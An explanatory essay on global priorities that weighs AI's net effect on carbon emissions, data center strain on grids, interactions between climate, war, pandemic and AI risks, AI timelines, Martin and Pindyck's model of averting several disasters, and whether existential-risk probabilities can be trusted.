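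Electricity for data centers causes about 0.18 Gt of CO2 a year, or 0.5% of all CO2 from burning fuel, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency expects this to double to about 0.35 Gt by 2035. If companies adopt AI quickly, emissions could reach 0.5 Gt, IEA analysts write on the Italian energy site RiEnergia. These figures cover only the electricity, so they leave out emissions from backup generators and from making chips and concrete.

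In the IEA's central projection, data centers would use almost three times as much electricity in 2035 as in 2024 but emit only twice as much CO2, because emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about a third on average. That depends on grids getting cleaner, but some American developers who can't wait for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. The IEA thinks 15–27 gigawatts (GW) of these may be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building by early 2026.

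AI accounts for little of the most recent rise in emissions. The IEA expects CO2 from electricity generation to rise by 1% in 2026. Gas prices jumped after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut off nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, so some countries switched from gas to coal. Weather also increased the use of coal and oil in the first half of the year.

### Local grids and electricity bills

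Data centers are a small part of world electricity demand but can overwhelm a local grid because developers build them close together. In December 2024, the grid operator for most of Texas had requests for 63 GW of new connections from large users, about three-quarters of them data centers. By January 2026 the requests had passed 230 GW, while the grid's record demand is 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's current peak, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

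Most of these projects will probably never be built. Developers often apply in several places for one data center, and China recently canceled many projects. But grid operators must plan before they know which requests are real, and if they build too much, other customers may have to pay for the excess.

New demand can raise or lower bills, because much of the cost of a power system is fixed. A region that spends $1 billion a year on its grid and power stations and sells 10 TWh has a fixed cost of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 TWh and the region doesn't need to build anything, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents. If the region has to spend another $400 million a year on lines and power stations, the fixed cost rises to 11.7 cents.

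The evidence so far is mixed. The IEA found no clear link between growth in electricity demand and changes in retail prices from 2019 to 2024 across American states, the European Union and parts of Asia. The comparison doesn't account for fuel prices, taxes or subsidies, and statewide averages can hide increases near clusters of data centers.

The clearest warning comes from PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and other eastern states. PJM pays power stations to be available in future years, and the price it pays hit the legal maximum in its two latest auctions. Its independent monitor named expected data center demand as a key cause, though delays in connecting new power stations and lower ratings for some gas plants also raised prices. But in Texas in March 2026, prices for power to be delivered up to 2030 were roughly flat, so traders there seemed to expect supply to keep up with demand.

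Some regulators have begun to make data centers pay more of the cost. Virginia has approved a new electricity rate for very large users, starting in January 2027, with minimum charges and exit fees. Quebec's state-owned utility has proposed charging data centers about double what other large customers pay.

Data centers could also use less power when the grid is short of electricity. The IEA estimates that if they did so for 0.1–1% of the year, or roughly 9 to 90 hours, existing power systems would have room for all the new data centers it expects by 2035. However, the chips cost far more than the electricity, so owners lose money whenever the chips sit idle.

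### Opposition to data centers

Local opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data center projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents objected to higher bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

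Climate campaigners share some of these concerns, and people who want to slow AI down may welcome the result. But a climate campaigner could accept a data center that runs on new wind and solar power, while someone who fears losing control of AI would object to the computing itself.

Local bans may also do less for the climate than they seem to. If a developer moves a project from one American state to another, emissions may hardly change. If the computing moves to eastern China, where coal supplies most of the electricity, emissions would rise. The bans cut emissions most if developers build less overall.

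### How much AI could cut

The largest recent estimate of the benefit comes from *Green and intelligent* (2025), an article in *npj Climate Action* by the economist Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues. They estimate that AI could cut emissions in just three sectors by 3.2–5.4 Gt a year by 2035. That is 5–9% of the world's current emissions and at least twice the 0.4–1.6 Gt they expect data centers to emit.

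| Sector | Emissions in 2023 | Cut from AI in 2035 | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 Gt | 1.8 Gt | Forecast and balance supply, so solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 Gt | 0.9–3.0 Gt | Make substitutes tastier and cheaper, raising their market share to 18–50% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 Gt | 0.5–0.6 Gt | Fill more seats through shared rides, find cheaper batteries and place chargers better |

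Stern and colleagues assumed that new products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They scored each product on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, and used the history of similar technologies to turn the scores into market shares. Then they raised some scores to reflect what AI might achieve by 2035 and calculated the new shares. The results therefore depend on their judgment of how much AI would improve each score.

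Almost all of the gap between 3.2 and 5.4 Gt comes from food. Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to take 8–14% of the meat and dairy market by 2035. To reach 5.4 Gt, substitutes would have to take as much as half, and AI would have to make them as cheap as every kind of meat and dairy product within nine years.

The estimate for electricity also looks high. Software can increase the supply of solar and wind power mainly by reducing the output that grid operators turn away when they have too much, and in most countries that is far less than a fifth of what solar and wind farms produce.

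Other choices make the estimate too low. Stern and colleagues left out heavy industry, buildings and aviation, as well as any help AI might give investors or policymakers. The underlying data are not public. Systemiq, a consultancy where six of the eight authors work, controls access to them, so outsiders can't easily test the assumptions.

The IEA estimates that existing AI tools could cut 1.4 Gt of CO2 in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025). The IEA's figure is lower than Stern and colleagues' partly because it covers different sectors. It leaves out food and the running of power grids, which make up most of the savings that Stern and colleagues expect. The two estimates overlap mainly on cars.

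The same tools could save 13.5 exajoules of energy, or about 3,750 TWh. That is roughly three times what data centers would use in 2035 in the IEA's Base Case, although much of the saving would be in fuel for engines and furnaces rather than electricity.

### What companies have measured

Companies already use AI for many of these purposes, but they mostly measure something other than emissions.

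- **Grids:** In Chile, an AI model forecasts wind output up to 15% more accurately than earlier methods, so the grid can take more wind power and waste less. In eight European countries, software controls 1.5 million heating and cooling devices and can cut demand by 2 GW when supplies are short.
- **Materials:** An American laboratory used AI to predict the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than with its usual calculations. One candidate could cut the lithium a battery needs by about 70%. Google DeepMind's GNoME system identified more than 2 million possible crystal structures, some of which might be useful for storing or generating energy.
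- **Forecasting:** Google's Flood Hub predicts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries. It can save lives, but it doesn't cut emissions.
- **Methane:** AI can find leaks from oil and gas equipment in satellite images, so that companies can repair them sooner. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, but finding a leak cuts emissions only if someone then fixes it.

None of these results is an estimate of tonnes of emissions avoided. To estimate how much better wind forecasts like Chile's could cut emissions worldwide, researchers have to assume how many grid operators would adopt the tool, how well it would work elsewhere and which power stations would run less. The IEA considers its case studies well documented but its extrapolation from them uncertain. A new battery material is even further from cutting emissions, because someone must first show that it lasts, build a factory and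 sell the batteries.

The AI that saves energy is also mostly different from the AI that drives the growth in data centers. Many energy tools use older, simpler methods, and specialized scientific models typically need thousands of times less energy than the largest language models, and often even less. A country could therefore have many of the benefits without most of the new data centers. According to illuminem's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, AI's climate promise could remain an "overhyped offset", much like a company's promise to cut emissions elsewhere while it keeps polluting.

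### Why the savings may not arrive

AI tools can cut emissions only if they are adopted. In 2025 the IEA said there was "no momentum" to ensure that the tools behind its 1.4 Gt estimate would spread widely, and that their effect in 2035 could be marginal. A year later, most of the successes it reported were still individual projects. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Data are also often scattered across old systems, and security rules limit what grid operators can share. Eco-Business reached a similar conclusion in *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

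Savings can also shrink through rebound effects, in which people use more of something because efficiency has made it cheaper. Suppose route-planning software cuts a delivery company's fuel per kilometer by 10%. If lower costs lead the company to drive 4% farther, it saves only 6.4% of its fuel. If it drives more than about 11% farther, it uses more fuel than before. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars that draw passengers away from public transport. That would work against the shared rides that Stern and colleagues count as a benefit. They left all rebound effects out of their estimate.

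AI's electricity use is growing even as AI becomes more efficient. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Answering every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would now take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use. But AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold, people must have run about 15 times as many tasks or moved to ones that use more energy. Making a video, or having an AI agent carry out a long piece of work, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

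Economic growth is a broader kind of rebound. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could raise world output in 2035 by 1.3–3.8%. From that estimate, the IEA calculates that energy demand would be 1,700–5,300 TWh (0.9–2.6%) higher. At the top of that range, the added demand would exceed all the energy that existing AI tools could save. The effect could be smaller if people spend their extra income on efficient appliances and electric cars, or if the growth happens mainly in office work.

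AI can also help companies find oil and gas and drill for them more cheaply. The estimate by Stern and colleagues excludes any effect of AI on polluting industries. Oil and gas cause a little over half of the 35 Gt of CO2 that the world emits each year from burning fuel. If AI made them cheap enough to raise their consumption by, hypothetically, 2%, annual emissions would rise by nearly 0.4 Gt, about as much as all data centers would emit in 2035. The true increase is hard to estimate because an extra barrel from one company partly replaces a barrel from another.

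### Would advanced AI make clean energy cheap?

Some people who expect AI to become much more capable think these estimates miss most of the benefit, because the IEA counts only tools that already exist. An AI system that could do years of research in weeks might design better solar cells, cheap long-lasting batteries or a working fusion reactor. If clean energy then cost much less than coal and gas, companies would switch without subsidies or climate laws.

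Some evidence supports this. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that nearly half of the emission cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 must come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. Steel, cement and aviation still lack cheap clean alternatives, so inventions could matter a lot there. AI companies could also bring costs down by being early customers. By the end of 2025 they had provisional agreements for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier, although few of these agreements commit anyone to pay and the first reactors won't run until around 2030.

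The main objection is that cheap technology isn't enough. Solar and wind power are already cheap, and companies in Texas have asked to connect 225 GW of them, more than two and a half times the state's record demand. Building these projects doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, but many are waiting for grid connections. Stern and colleagues themselves expect AI to do very little to speed the adoption of solar and wind power, because both are already affordable. Local opponents can also block power lines, just as they can block data centers. Past forecasts are another reason for caution, since clean hydrogen and machines that remove CO2 from the air have progressed much more slowly than forecasters expected.

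AI might ease some of these bottlenecks. Software could speed up the studies engineers must do before connecting a power station, and robots could eventually make construction cheaper. Very cheap batteries would also let a solar farm serve nearby customers without waiting for a long-distance line. But people would still decide whether to grant permits and when to close working coal plants, and a government could use cheap power to expand its economy while keeping its coal mines open.

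Politics can also change energy use faster than inventions do. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA* that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* describes the Hormuz crisis as "turbocharging" the switch to electricity. Advanced AI could therefore have a large effect on the climate after 2050 but little by 2035.

### The net effect by 2035

The IEA declines to add up its estimates because some are much more reliable than others. It bases its data center figures on server shipments, its savings estimates on scaled-up case studies, and its estimate of the growth effect on economic models. A rough sum is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

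Data centers would emit 0.35–0.5 Gt. If emissions rise in proportion to energy demand, AI-led growth would add another 0.3–0.9 Gt, for a total of about 0.65–1.4 Gt. The table subtracts different amounts of savings from that total, and leaves out oil and gas extraction and any breakthrough in clean energy.

| Savings from AI in 2035 | Gt saved | Net change if AI adds 0.65 Gt | Net change if AI adds 1.4 Gt |
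|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.65 | +1.4 |
| A quarter of the IEA's potential | 0.35 | +0.3 | +1.05 |
| All of the IEA's potential | 1.4 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Stern and colleagues, low | 3.2 | −2.55 | −1.8 |
| Stern and colleagues, high | 5.4 | −4.75 | −4.0 |

The net effect ranges from an increase of about 1.4 Gt a year (2% of current world emissions) to a cut of nearly 5 Gt (8%). The evidence on adoption fits the upper rows better, so a small increase by 2035 looks more likely than a large cut.

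Even the best and worst cases in the table would change warming only modestly. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 Gt of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If the annual effect stayed the same from 2035 to 2100, the worst case would add about 0.04°C and the best would prevent about 0.14°C, compared with the 2.8°C expected under current policies. On these numbers, AI's energy use is a weak reason to rank climate change differently.

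Whether AI raises or cuts emissions depends mostly on how widely companies adopt its emissions-saving uses. In the IEA's central projection, they would need to achieve a quarter of the savings the IEA thinks possible to cancel data center emissions alone. To cancel the growth effect as well, they would need about half of those savings if growth is slow and about 90% if it is fast. Even the lower estimate of savings by Stern and colleagues is larger than the IEA's, so achieving a fifth to two-fifths of it would be enough.

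The size of the economic boom matters nearly as much. The OECD estimates a modest gain, but many people who put AI risk first expect AI to transform the economy. In the IEA's calculations, energy demand rises by about 0.7% for every 1% of extra output. If AI made the world 30% richer by 2035 and that ratio held, energy demand would be about 20% higher. With today's mix of fuels, that would add roughly 7 Gt of CO2 a year, more than the largest savings in the table. The effect on the climate would then depend on whether the richer economy also built clean power stations and grids fast enough to meet the extra demand.

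## What happens to a ranking when the risks affect one another?

AI's effect on emissions is probably too small to change how climate change ranks, but global threats can affect one another in other ways. Drought could help start a war between nuclear powers, and an AI system could help a terrorist design a virus. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework scores each problem separately, so a ranking can omit these links or count them twice.

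Links like these make one threat a risk factor for another. Ord's definition of a risk factor, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use, also covers anything that makes people less able to respond to a catastrophe. A trade dispute that kept countries from sharing vaccines would count, even if it did not help cause the outbreak.

### Why separate scores go wrong

In the invented world with a flood and a crop blight, the flood (a 30% chance) would cause 3 million expected deaths and the blight (a 5% chance of killing 200 million people) would cause 10 million. If a flood would also ruin seed stores and make the blight three times as likely, the chance of blight would be about 9.4% after a flood and 3.1% without one, which is still 5% overall. Preventing the flood would then avert its own 3 million expected deaths and another 3.75 million from the blight, so the flood's importance more than doubles.

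The new total for the flood and the old one for the blight add up to 16.75 million, but the two threats together cause only 13 million expected deaths. The same 3.75 million deaths appear in both totals, because either flood defenses or resistant crops would avert them. If someone else pays for the crops first, preventing the flood again averts only 3 million expected deaths.

Even a strong link between risks may not change where the next dollar should go. An extra $100 million for flood defenses would now avert 22,500 expected deaths instead of 10,000, but the same money spent fighting the blight would still avert 200,000.

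### Climate change and war

In *Climate change*, 80,000 Hours puts the chance that warming directly causes human extinction at less than 1 in 1,000,000, but guesses that warming adds about 1 in 10,000 to the risk by making other threats worse, mainly war between great powers. Rising seas, heat and failed harvests would push people to move, which could strain the countries that receive them and worsen disputes over land and water. Half a meter of sea level rise would displace 72 million people if governments did nothing, although dikes and similar defenses could reduce that to less than half a million. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether water shortages would also raise the risk of war over Kashmir between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons.

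The evidence that climate change contributes to conflict is better for small conflicts than for large ones. The IPCC has linked climate change to urban riots and unrest, and to changes in the length and severity of existing conflicts, but it treats climate as one cause among many. Skeptics on the Effective Altruism Forum say researchers have found no evidence that climate change has caused a war between states. The usual explanations for how the United States might go to war with China or Russia are one power overtaking another, both sides' commitments in places like Taiwan or Ukraine, or a false alarm mistaken for an attack. Warming has little to do with any of these. It could more plausibly contribute to a war in South Asia, where a severe heat wave could ruin harvests and set off migration between two hostile neighbors.

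80,000 Hours expects governments to cooperate against global threats if they can, but worries that warming will make them less able to. The discussion under *Should longtermists focus more on climate resilience* adds that leaders may not respond rationally even when they could.

Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, has defended the figure of 1 in 10,000 with rough estimates. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 directly and 1 in 1,000 indirectly, and thinks climate change is probably responsible for much less than 10% of that risk. If its share is 1%, warming adds only about 1 in 100,000 through nuclear war. He also guesses that the existential risk from a war between great powers is about 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten, so climate change's share of that must be smaller still. Each path from warming to extinction requires several unlikely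 events, and he thinks a disaster that leaves survivors is far more likely.

Including indirect risk makes climate change about 100 times as important as counting only its direct risk. But Hilton puts the risk from AI at around 1%, so on his figures AI is still about 100 times as important as climate change. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for AI, the ratio is 38.

The weak point in this comparison is the guess about indirect risk. 80,000 Hours reached it partly by assuming that the indirect risk is at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the direct one. An earlier version of the profile put the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000. Critics objected that the two numbers need not be related, since a threat could be almost incapable of killing everyone by itself and still cause a great deal of trouble. Hilton's calculation is a better argument because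 it starts from the risk of war, but its 1% share is also a guess. One researcher who distrusts such estimates would put climate change's contribution between under 0.01% and 2%. The top of that range is five times the superforecasters' figure for AI.

### AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons

Someone who wants to cause a pandemic needs the knowledge and materials to make the pathogen. AI could supply the knowledge. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out such an attack, 1% of them know how to make the pathogen, and 10% of those can get the materials. There will be one attack. If AI raises the share with the knowledge to 10%, there will be ten. Halving the share who can get the materials would then prevent five attacks, compared with half an attack before.

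Progress in AI can therefore make ordinary biosecurity work, such as checking who buys dangerous materials, more valuable. It also makes the boundary between AI risk and biosecurity less useful to a funder, because either a safeguard on the AI system or a check at the supplier could stop the same attack. EA Funds' new fund supports biological work only where it overlaps with AI, so it can pay for both measures but not for protection against natural pandemics or attacks that don't involve AI.

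Evidence on how much AI raises the risk of the worst pandemics is mostly expert judgment. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave their highest rating to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, but that category covers many harms besides disease, so the rating doesn't measure the added pandemic risk.

AI could affect nuclear stability through politics as well as through weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how a contest between technological powers could discourage cooperation, tempt governments to skip safety precautions and raise the chance of armed conflict. They cite a US government commission that described America's technological lead as under threat. They also draw on the idea of structural risk, in which an AI system does harm by changing the situation around it, without malfunctioning or being misused. For example, a system that finds missile submarines could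 work as designed and pass every test for faults, yet still make the other side more likely to fire early in a crisis.

These routes are plausible. The commission's warning is evidence of rivalry, but it doesn't show that the rivalry has made nuclear war more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose to set aside most of AI's benefits. Better analysis of radar and satellite data, for example, might prevent false alarms that could start a war, so the net effect could be smaller than their account suggests.

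### Should donors tackle a threat directly?

Someone worried that warming will cause a nuclear war could work on warming or on nuclear war. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises people to work on the threat itself, especially if the indirect route already gets a lot of money, as climate change does. If climate change accounted for 1% of the risk of nuclear war, cutting climate change by a tenth would cut that risk by a thousandth. If accidental launches accounted for a fifth of the risk, preventing one in 200 of them would have the same effect. Cutting climate change by a tenth would take an enormous effort by many governments, while a few changes to warning systems might be enough to prevent that many accidents.

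80,000 Hours makes an exception for a cause that worsens many different problems at once. It compares this to a company whose sources of income are all failing for seemingly different reasons, where fixing a bad company culture might be more efficient than rescuing each one. 80,000 Hours doesn't think climate change is such a cause, because there aren't many different ways for humanity to go extinct, so people can work on each one.

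Problems other than climate change also have side effects. Pandemics can raise tensions between countries, peace between great powers would make it easier to cut emissions, and less factory farming would mean fewer chances for a virus to jump from animals to people. A ranking that counts side effects only for climate work would be biased toward it.

The rule assumes that direct work can succeed. A critic gave the extreme example of a world in which the safety of AI depends entirely on international politics in 2035, so technical research makes no difference. If two governments are racing and won't use a safety method that slows them down, diplomats who know little about AI could do more than the researchers who invented the method. Rivalry between great powers also comes closer than climate change to meeting 80,000 Hours' exception to the rule, since it could worsen the risks from AI, nuclear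 weapons and pandemics.

Working on a factor that contributes to a risk is generally better than working on the risk directly when the share of the risk that the factor causes, multiplied by the share of the factor that a grant would remove, is larger than the share of the risk that the same grant would remove directly. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate work might be the best way to prevent a great power war, but thinks this is unlikely.

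### Do short AI timelines make other causes pointless?

Some people in effective altruism go further and argue that AI makes work on other problems almost useless. They expect AI that transforms the world to arrive within years, and think it will undo any progress made on those problems. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have examined three versions of this argument.

One argument for prioritizing AI risk is that people don't need to spend decades fighting malaria or cutting emissions if a superintelligent system that shares our goals will soon do it better. But inventing a solution is only part of the work. Someone also has to make it reliable, build it at scale, pay for it and persuade people to accept it. Drugs that control HIV already exist, but patients can lose access when governments cut the programs that deliver them. People who oppose a solution will have AI too. A system that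 makes cultured meat cheaper could also make factory farms more profitable, and a system that obeys human laws would have to work within laws that protect those farms. The argument is stronger for malaria, where no industry wants the disease to spread, although work that saves lives in the next few years is valuable even if AI cures the disease later.

The argument that misaligned AI will make other problems moot implies that other work is nearly worthless only if disaster is nearly certain, and even then the people helped before the disaster still benefit. Ord estimates a 10% chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, so a health program keeps at least 90% of its value. Progress against poverty will not last if AI kills everyone, but the same is true of nuclear war, and few people think that everyone should stop working on everything else until the world has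 eliminated nuclear weapons.

Some argue that upheaval from AI will make present plans obsolete, so it is better to save money and wait until the world settles down. Critics reply that some knowledge will last, such as what makes animals suffer or how people form moral beliefs. A field that stops work also loses its experts, and may have nobody left who can use the new technology when it arrives. If AI is as likely to help a plan as to ruin it, the plan may still be the best one available. Uncertainty about the future of AI also applies to AI safety projects, which could be aimed at the wrong kind of system.

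All three versions treat the arrival of advanced AI as a single event that decides everything after it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction about nuclear weapons in 1951. He thought that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinguished, civilization in ruins or one government in control of all the major weapons. None of these happened, and much of the diplomacy and military planning that existed before the bomb continued to matter. AI may be more disruptive than nuclear weapons, but Russell's error is a good reason not to plan for only two or three possible futures.

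The critics' reply doesn't rule out a weaker argument, that AI might reduce the value of other projects by half or more without making them useless. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI will make today's emissions cuts unnecessary, so that the cuts keep 60% of their value. On the superforecasters' figures and the latest funding, AI safety's lead per dollar over climate work then rises by about two-thirds, from 25–39 times to about 42–65 times. Replacing the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk with Ord's raises the lead 26-fold. A funder who puts AI first therefore mostly does so because the danger seems large, and doesn't need to believe that other work is pointless. The critics don't dispute that case, since they set out only to show that AI doesn't cancel the value of everything else.

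Short AI timelines also affect which projects to choose within each cause. One commenter suggests that climate funders who expect AI soon should focus less on cutting emissions and more on disasters possible in the next couple of decades, such as extreme weather on several continents at once. Pandemic funders would fund early warning systems before better ventilation in every building, and nuclear funders would try to prevent crises before negotiating large cuts in arsenals. A reliable warning system for new diseases would also help if AI caused the outbreak.

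### If AI arrives later

If advanced AI is decades away, other threats have more time to cause a catastrophe first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligent AI. If that transition goes well, the AI might end the state risks.

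Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century. If the danger is constant, that is about 0.13% over the four years to 2030 and 1.1% over the 34 years to 2060. If safe superintelligence would end that danger, preventing pandemics until then is worth roughly eight times as much if it arrives in 2060 as in 2030. Expecting superintelligence later is therefore a reason to give more to biosecurity and nuclear security.

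It is harder to say whether people should want AI to arrive later. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years. On these guesses, each year of delay would cut the risk by about one percentage point. Natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so they are no reason to build AI sooner.

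Human-made threats add more risk. Ord's estimates imply about a 6.7% chance of existential catastrophe this century from everything except AI, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which is still much less than one point. The superforecasters' medians lead to a different answer. If 50 years of research would remove their whole 0.38% risk of extinction from AI, each year of delay would reduce that risk by less than 0.008 points. Other causes of extinction would add about 0.008 points a year, so the two effects roughly cancel.

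Both estimates assume that AI does not affect the other risks until superintelligence arrives. If weaker systems already help people design pathogens, a delay to superintelligence could become more dangerous as those systems spread. McAleese also notes that a war could increase the risk from AI. Preventing wars and pandemics would make a longer delay safer, whichever estimate is right.

### When every project passes but the full set fails

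Paying to prevent one disaster affects whether a government should pay to prevent the next. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government can be wrong to undertake every project even when each is worth its cost on its own.

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve what people can consume. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and at that date. People would be willing to give up as much as 40% to avert one, so averting either passes a cost-benefit test. Welfare is minus the sum of 1 divided by consumption today and 1 divided by consumption later, so numbers closer to zero are better.

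| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting both disasters is better than averting neither, but averting only one is best. Paying to avert the first disaster leaves people poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more. They would give up only 33% of what they have left to avert the second disaster, but averting it costs 35%.

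Their general rule covers any number of disasters that strike at random. For each one, w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to avert it, and τ is the share it would actually cost. The number η measures how much more a dollar matters to people when they are poorer. Martin and Pindyck convert w and τ into a benefit B and a cost K, both measured in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1, where η is greater than 1.

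If each project has a benefit B and a cost K, the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s). In another example, averting disaster A has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while averting disaster B and averting disaster C each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

| Disasters averted | 1 + benefits | Costs multiplied | Score |
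|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| A and B | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| B and C | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

A government that could afford only one project should avert A, but one that can choose any combination should avert B and C and not A. Working down a ranked list would give the wrong answer, because whether A is worth averting depends on which other disasters are averted. The only general method is to score every combination, of which there are 128 for seven disasters, though any project that costs more than people would pay for it on its own can be ruled out from the start.

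Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven threats, not including AI, using figures they call very rough. They assumed that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by 20% on average, and that averting it would cost 4% of consumption forever. With η at 2, the best set of threats to avert leaves out climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, it includes climate change and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, because people who are more averse to large losses care more about a rare but severe disaster.

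The rule matters much more to governments than to foundations. Donors expect to spend about $1.8 billion on AI safety in 2026, less than 0.002% of world output, which is too little to make society noticeably poorer. Donors can therefore compare projects one at a time, as long as they allow for links between the risks. A permanent cost of 4% of consumption is large enough to affect what else a country can afford.

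Martin and Pindyck's model treats disasters as permanent losses of income, so it fits warming or a severe pandemic better than extinction. In their two-disaster example, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avert a disaster if it were the only one, and 40% if they faced another as well, because the other disaster would leave them poorer and less able to bear the loss. In Thorstad's model, other dangers weaken the case for averting one, because they might kill everyone even if it were averted.

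## Are these rankings arbitrary?

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the best set of disasters to avert includes climate change only if people dislike large losses strongly enough. If all rankings of global threats work like this, people can get the order they want by choosing the inputs. Critics question four of those choices: the probabilities, what each cause includes, how different kinds of harm are weighed against each other, and who gets to decide.

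### Can anyone justify the probabilities?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. They think a forecaster can convince a skeptic only by counting similar past events, reasoning from a sound theory, or pointing to a record of good predictions.

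Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Human extinction from AI has no similar past events and no comparable theory. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

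A good track record can't fill the gap either, because it doesn't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give different answers to only 1% of questions, and their scores on those are nearly the same. With a floor of ε (here 0.01), the better forecaster's average lead is about ε² on the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. Luck moves each score by far more than that, so telling the two apart would take roughly 1/ε⁴ questions, or 100 million. On the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion.

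Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is also unlimited for forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the high end of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor aim these arguments at governments. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the forecasts, and they accept that people can in principle put probabilities on unique events. They worry that a state might restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A foundation doesn't restrict anyone's freedom by paying for research.

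Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is a sensible rule for lawmakers, but a donor can lose as much by underrating a threat as by overrating it. One reader of the essay pointed out that, given the uncertainty, the risk could be higher than forecast as well as lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they have no reference class for that claim either.

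Forecasters' recent errors about AI have mostly been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over 18 months superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year, and it had solved one of these famous open questions in mathematics by November. These errors were about how fast AI improves, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of how many people it will kill.

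Some researchers trust the superforecasters more despite this record. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives three reasons: people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates, those who gave high ones showed signs of pessimistic bias, and the little evidence on track records slightly favors superforecasters. In one study, they were better than academics at giving ranges for the effects of development programs two to nine years later. The median superforecaster's estimate of catastrophic risk was about the same as a domain expert's at the 15th to 20th percentile. Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust the superforecasters over the AI specialists if they had to choose. Todd's results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters more on AI in particular.

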